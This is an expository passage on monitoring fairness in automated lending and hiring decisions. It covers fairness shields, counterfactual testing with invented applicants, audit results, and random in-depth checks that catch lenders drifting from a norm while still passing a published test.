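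In simulated sequences of 100 decisions, ordinary and fairness-trained models broke the equal-approval norm in 44% of cases without a shield (a program that enforces the norm) and never with one. When the norm let groups' approval rates differ by up to 10 percentage points, accuracy fell by at most about 9%. But for a norm that compares only people who deserve approval, it fell by about 60% on the German Credit dataset. *Algorithmic Fairness*, by Cano and colleagues, shows that under mild assumptions a program can enforce any of the fairness norms they consider with high confidence if lost accuracy doesn't matter, but these results suggest that it often will.

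A simple shield leaves decisions alone until the norm is about to fail and then overrides them every time. The shields in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) override decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the running average moves away from its target. For example, if the target is 50% and the chance of an override is 3 × (average − 0.5)², that chance is 3% when the average is 60% and 12% when the average is 70%. These shields can keep the average within a tolerated range with high probability and bring it to the target in the long run.

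Both kinds of shield can cause breaches of a norm that similar individuals be treated alike. They don't receive applicants' incomes or other details, so they can't identify comparable applicants. If women's approval rate is too high, a shield may refuse a woman the model approved, even though a comparable woman got a loan the day before.

The rules that Akash and colleagues add to a network use applicants' details. Their method changes the protected attributes in a set of applications and marks the applications whose decision changes. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to find what the marked applications have in common. A resulting rule might cover applicants aged 20 or under with at most three earlier offences. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system can change the decision or refer the case to a person.

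In a small hiring program written for research, these rules reduced discriminatory decisions from 2,250 out of 30,000 to 2. They were less effective on neural networks. They also target only differences linked to protected attributes, so they would not help Carla if her rate was high for another reason.

### Testing with invented applicants

A lender that handles 5,000 applications a year and compares them on ten features might see one comparable pair every two years, as calculated earlier. If the monitor can run the network on invented applications, it doesn't have to wait for such pairs. It can take each real application, raise or lower all ten features by the permitted amounts, and check whether the rate changes by more than 0.25 points.

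Moving each of ten details up or down gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or about 5 million runs a year, which is manageable for a small network. These runs test only the corners of the permitted region. If raising a given detail always moves the rate in the same direction, the largest difference is at a corner, but an ordinary network may have a spike between the corners. The runs also can't detect a rate that a manager raised afterwards.

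Barach's hiring audit is a simpler example that uses one invented copy of each applicant. Barach trained a model on the Adult census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and audited that model rather than commercial hiring software. A positive prediction counted as a decision to advance the candidate. Giving the copies the protected attributes of an advantaged group changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions, and 0.9% of all decisions changed from rejecting the candidate to advancing them.

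Barach then ranked decisions by how much the score changed. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the wrongly rejected candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers chose people by group. The audit can do better than this, because the second run shows which rejected candidates would have advanced. Reviewers could find all the wrongly rejected candidates by looking only at those 0.9%.

Correcting the flagged decisions did not make the groups' selection rates equal. Women's selection rate rose from about 8% of men's to about 45%, still well below the 80% that a common US test for discrimination requires. Barach attributes the remaining gap to details such as education and working hours, which the audit left unchanged although they are correlated with the protected attributes.

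Tests with invented applicants can also reveal differences that don't affect the decision. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral-7B refused the two versions of an application about equally often. But when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for the version with the minority neighbourhood in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. A longer list of reasons gives that applicant more to fix before trying again, so a monitor that compared only approvals would miss this disadvantage.

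### Keeping invented applicants realistic

Changing one detail can make an application impossible. Akash and colleagues point out that when a program changes an applicant's sex from male to female, it must also change "husband" to "wife". Financial details depend on one another in the same way. If an applicant earns $6,000 a month and would pay $1,800, the payments are 30% of income. Raising the income to $6,100 without lowering the percentage to 29.5% makes the application inconsistent. A network may not have been trained on any applications like this, so a strange rate for one may not be evidence of how real borrowers fare.

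Agarwal and colleagues avoided impossible neighbourhoods by taking the details from a real one nearby with a relative income within 10% of the original's. They used only applications from minority neighbourhoods and discarded those without a match, so their 42,436 eligible records yielded 8,373 pairs. Strict matching makes the test more believable, but it tends to exclude unusual applicants, who also have the fewest real cases for comparison.

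### Passing the check while drifting from the norm

One objection to all substitute norms is that a lender can learn to satisfy them while moving away from the original. The diesel scandal is an example. Biewer and colleagues explain that it was possible because regulators relied on a single, precisely defined test, which software could easily recognise. Carmakers sold millions of cars with such software over more than ten years.

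A lender could drift from the norm without meaning to cheat. Suppose it trains its network with a penalty for any rate outside the published grid's range. The penalty does nothing to keep Anna's and Carla's rates close together within that range, so the gap may widen each time the lender retrains the network, and the monitor would still report that every file passed.

The regulator can expose this drift by keeping the grid for everyday monitoring and also checking some borrowers in depth, picked at random after the lender has set their rates. For each one, it checks the original margin norm by searching the full records for comparable borrowers and by running the network on realistic invented ones. If such a check would find a breach for 1% of borrowers, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The lender could tune its network to pass these checks, but since it doesn't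 know whom the regulator will pick, it would have to keep to the margin norm for nearly everyone.

The checks are too expensive for the regulator to run on every file, because they need full records, working copies of old versions and an agreed measure of similarity. They are also much better at detecting widespread drift than a single breach. If Anna's and Carla's rates were the only breach among 5,000 borrowers, 300 random checks would include at least one of the two women only about 12% of the time.
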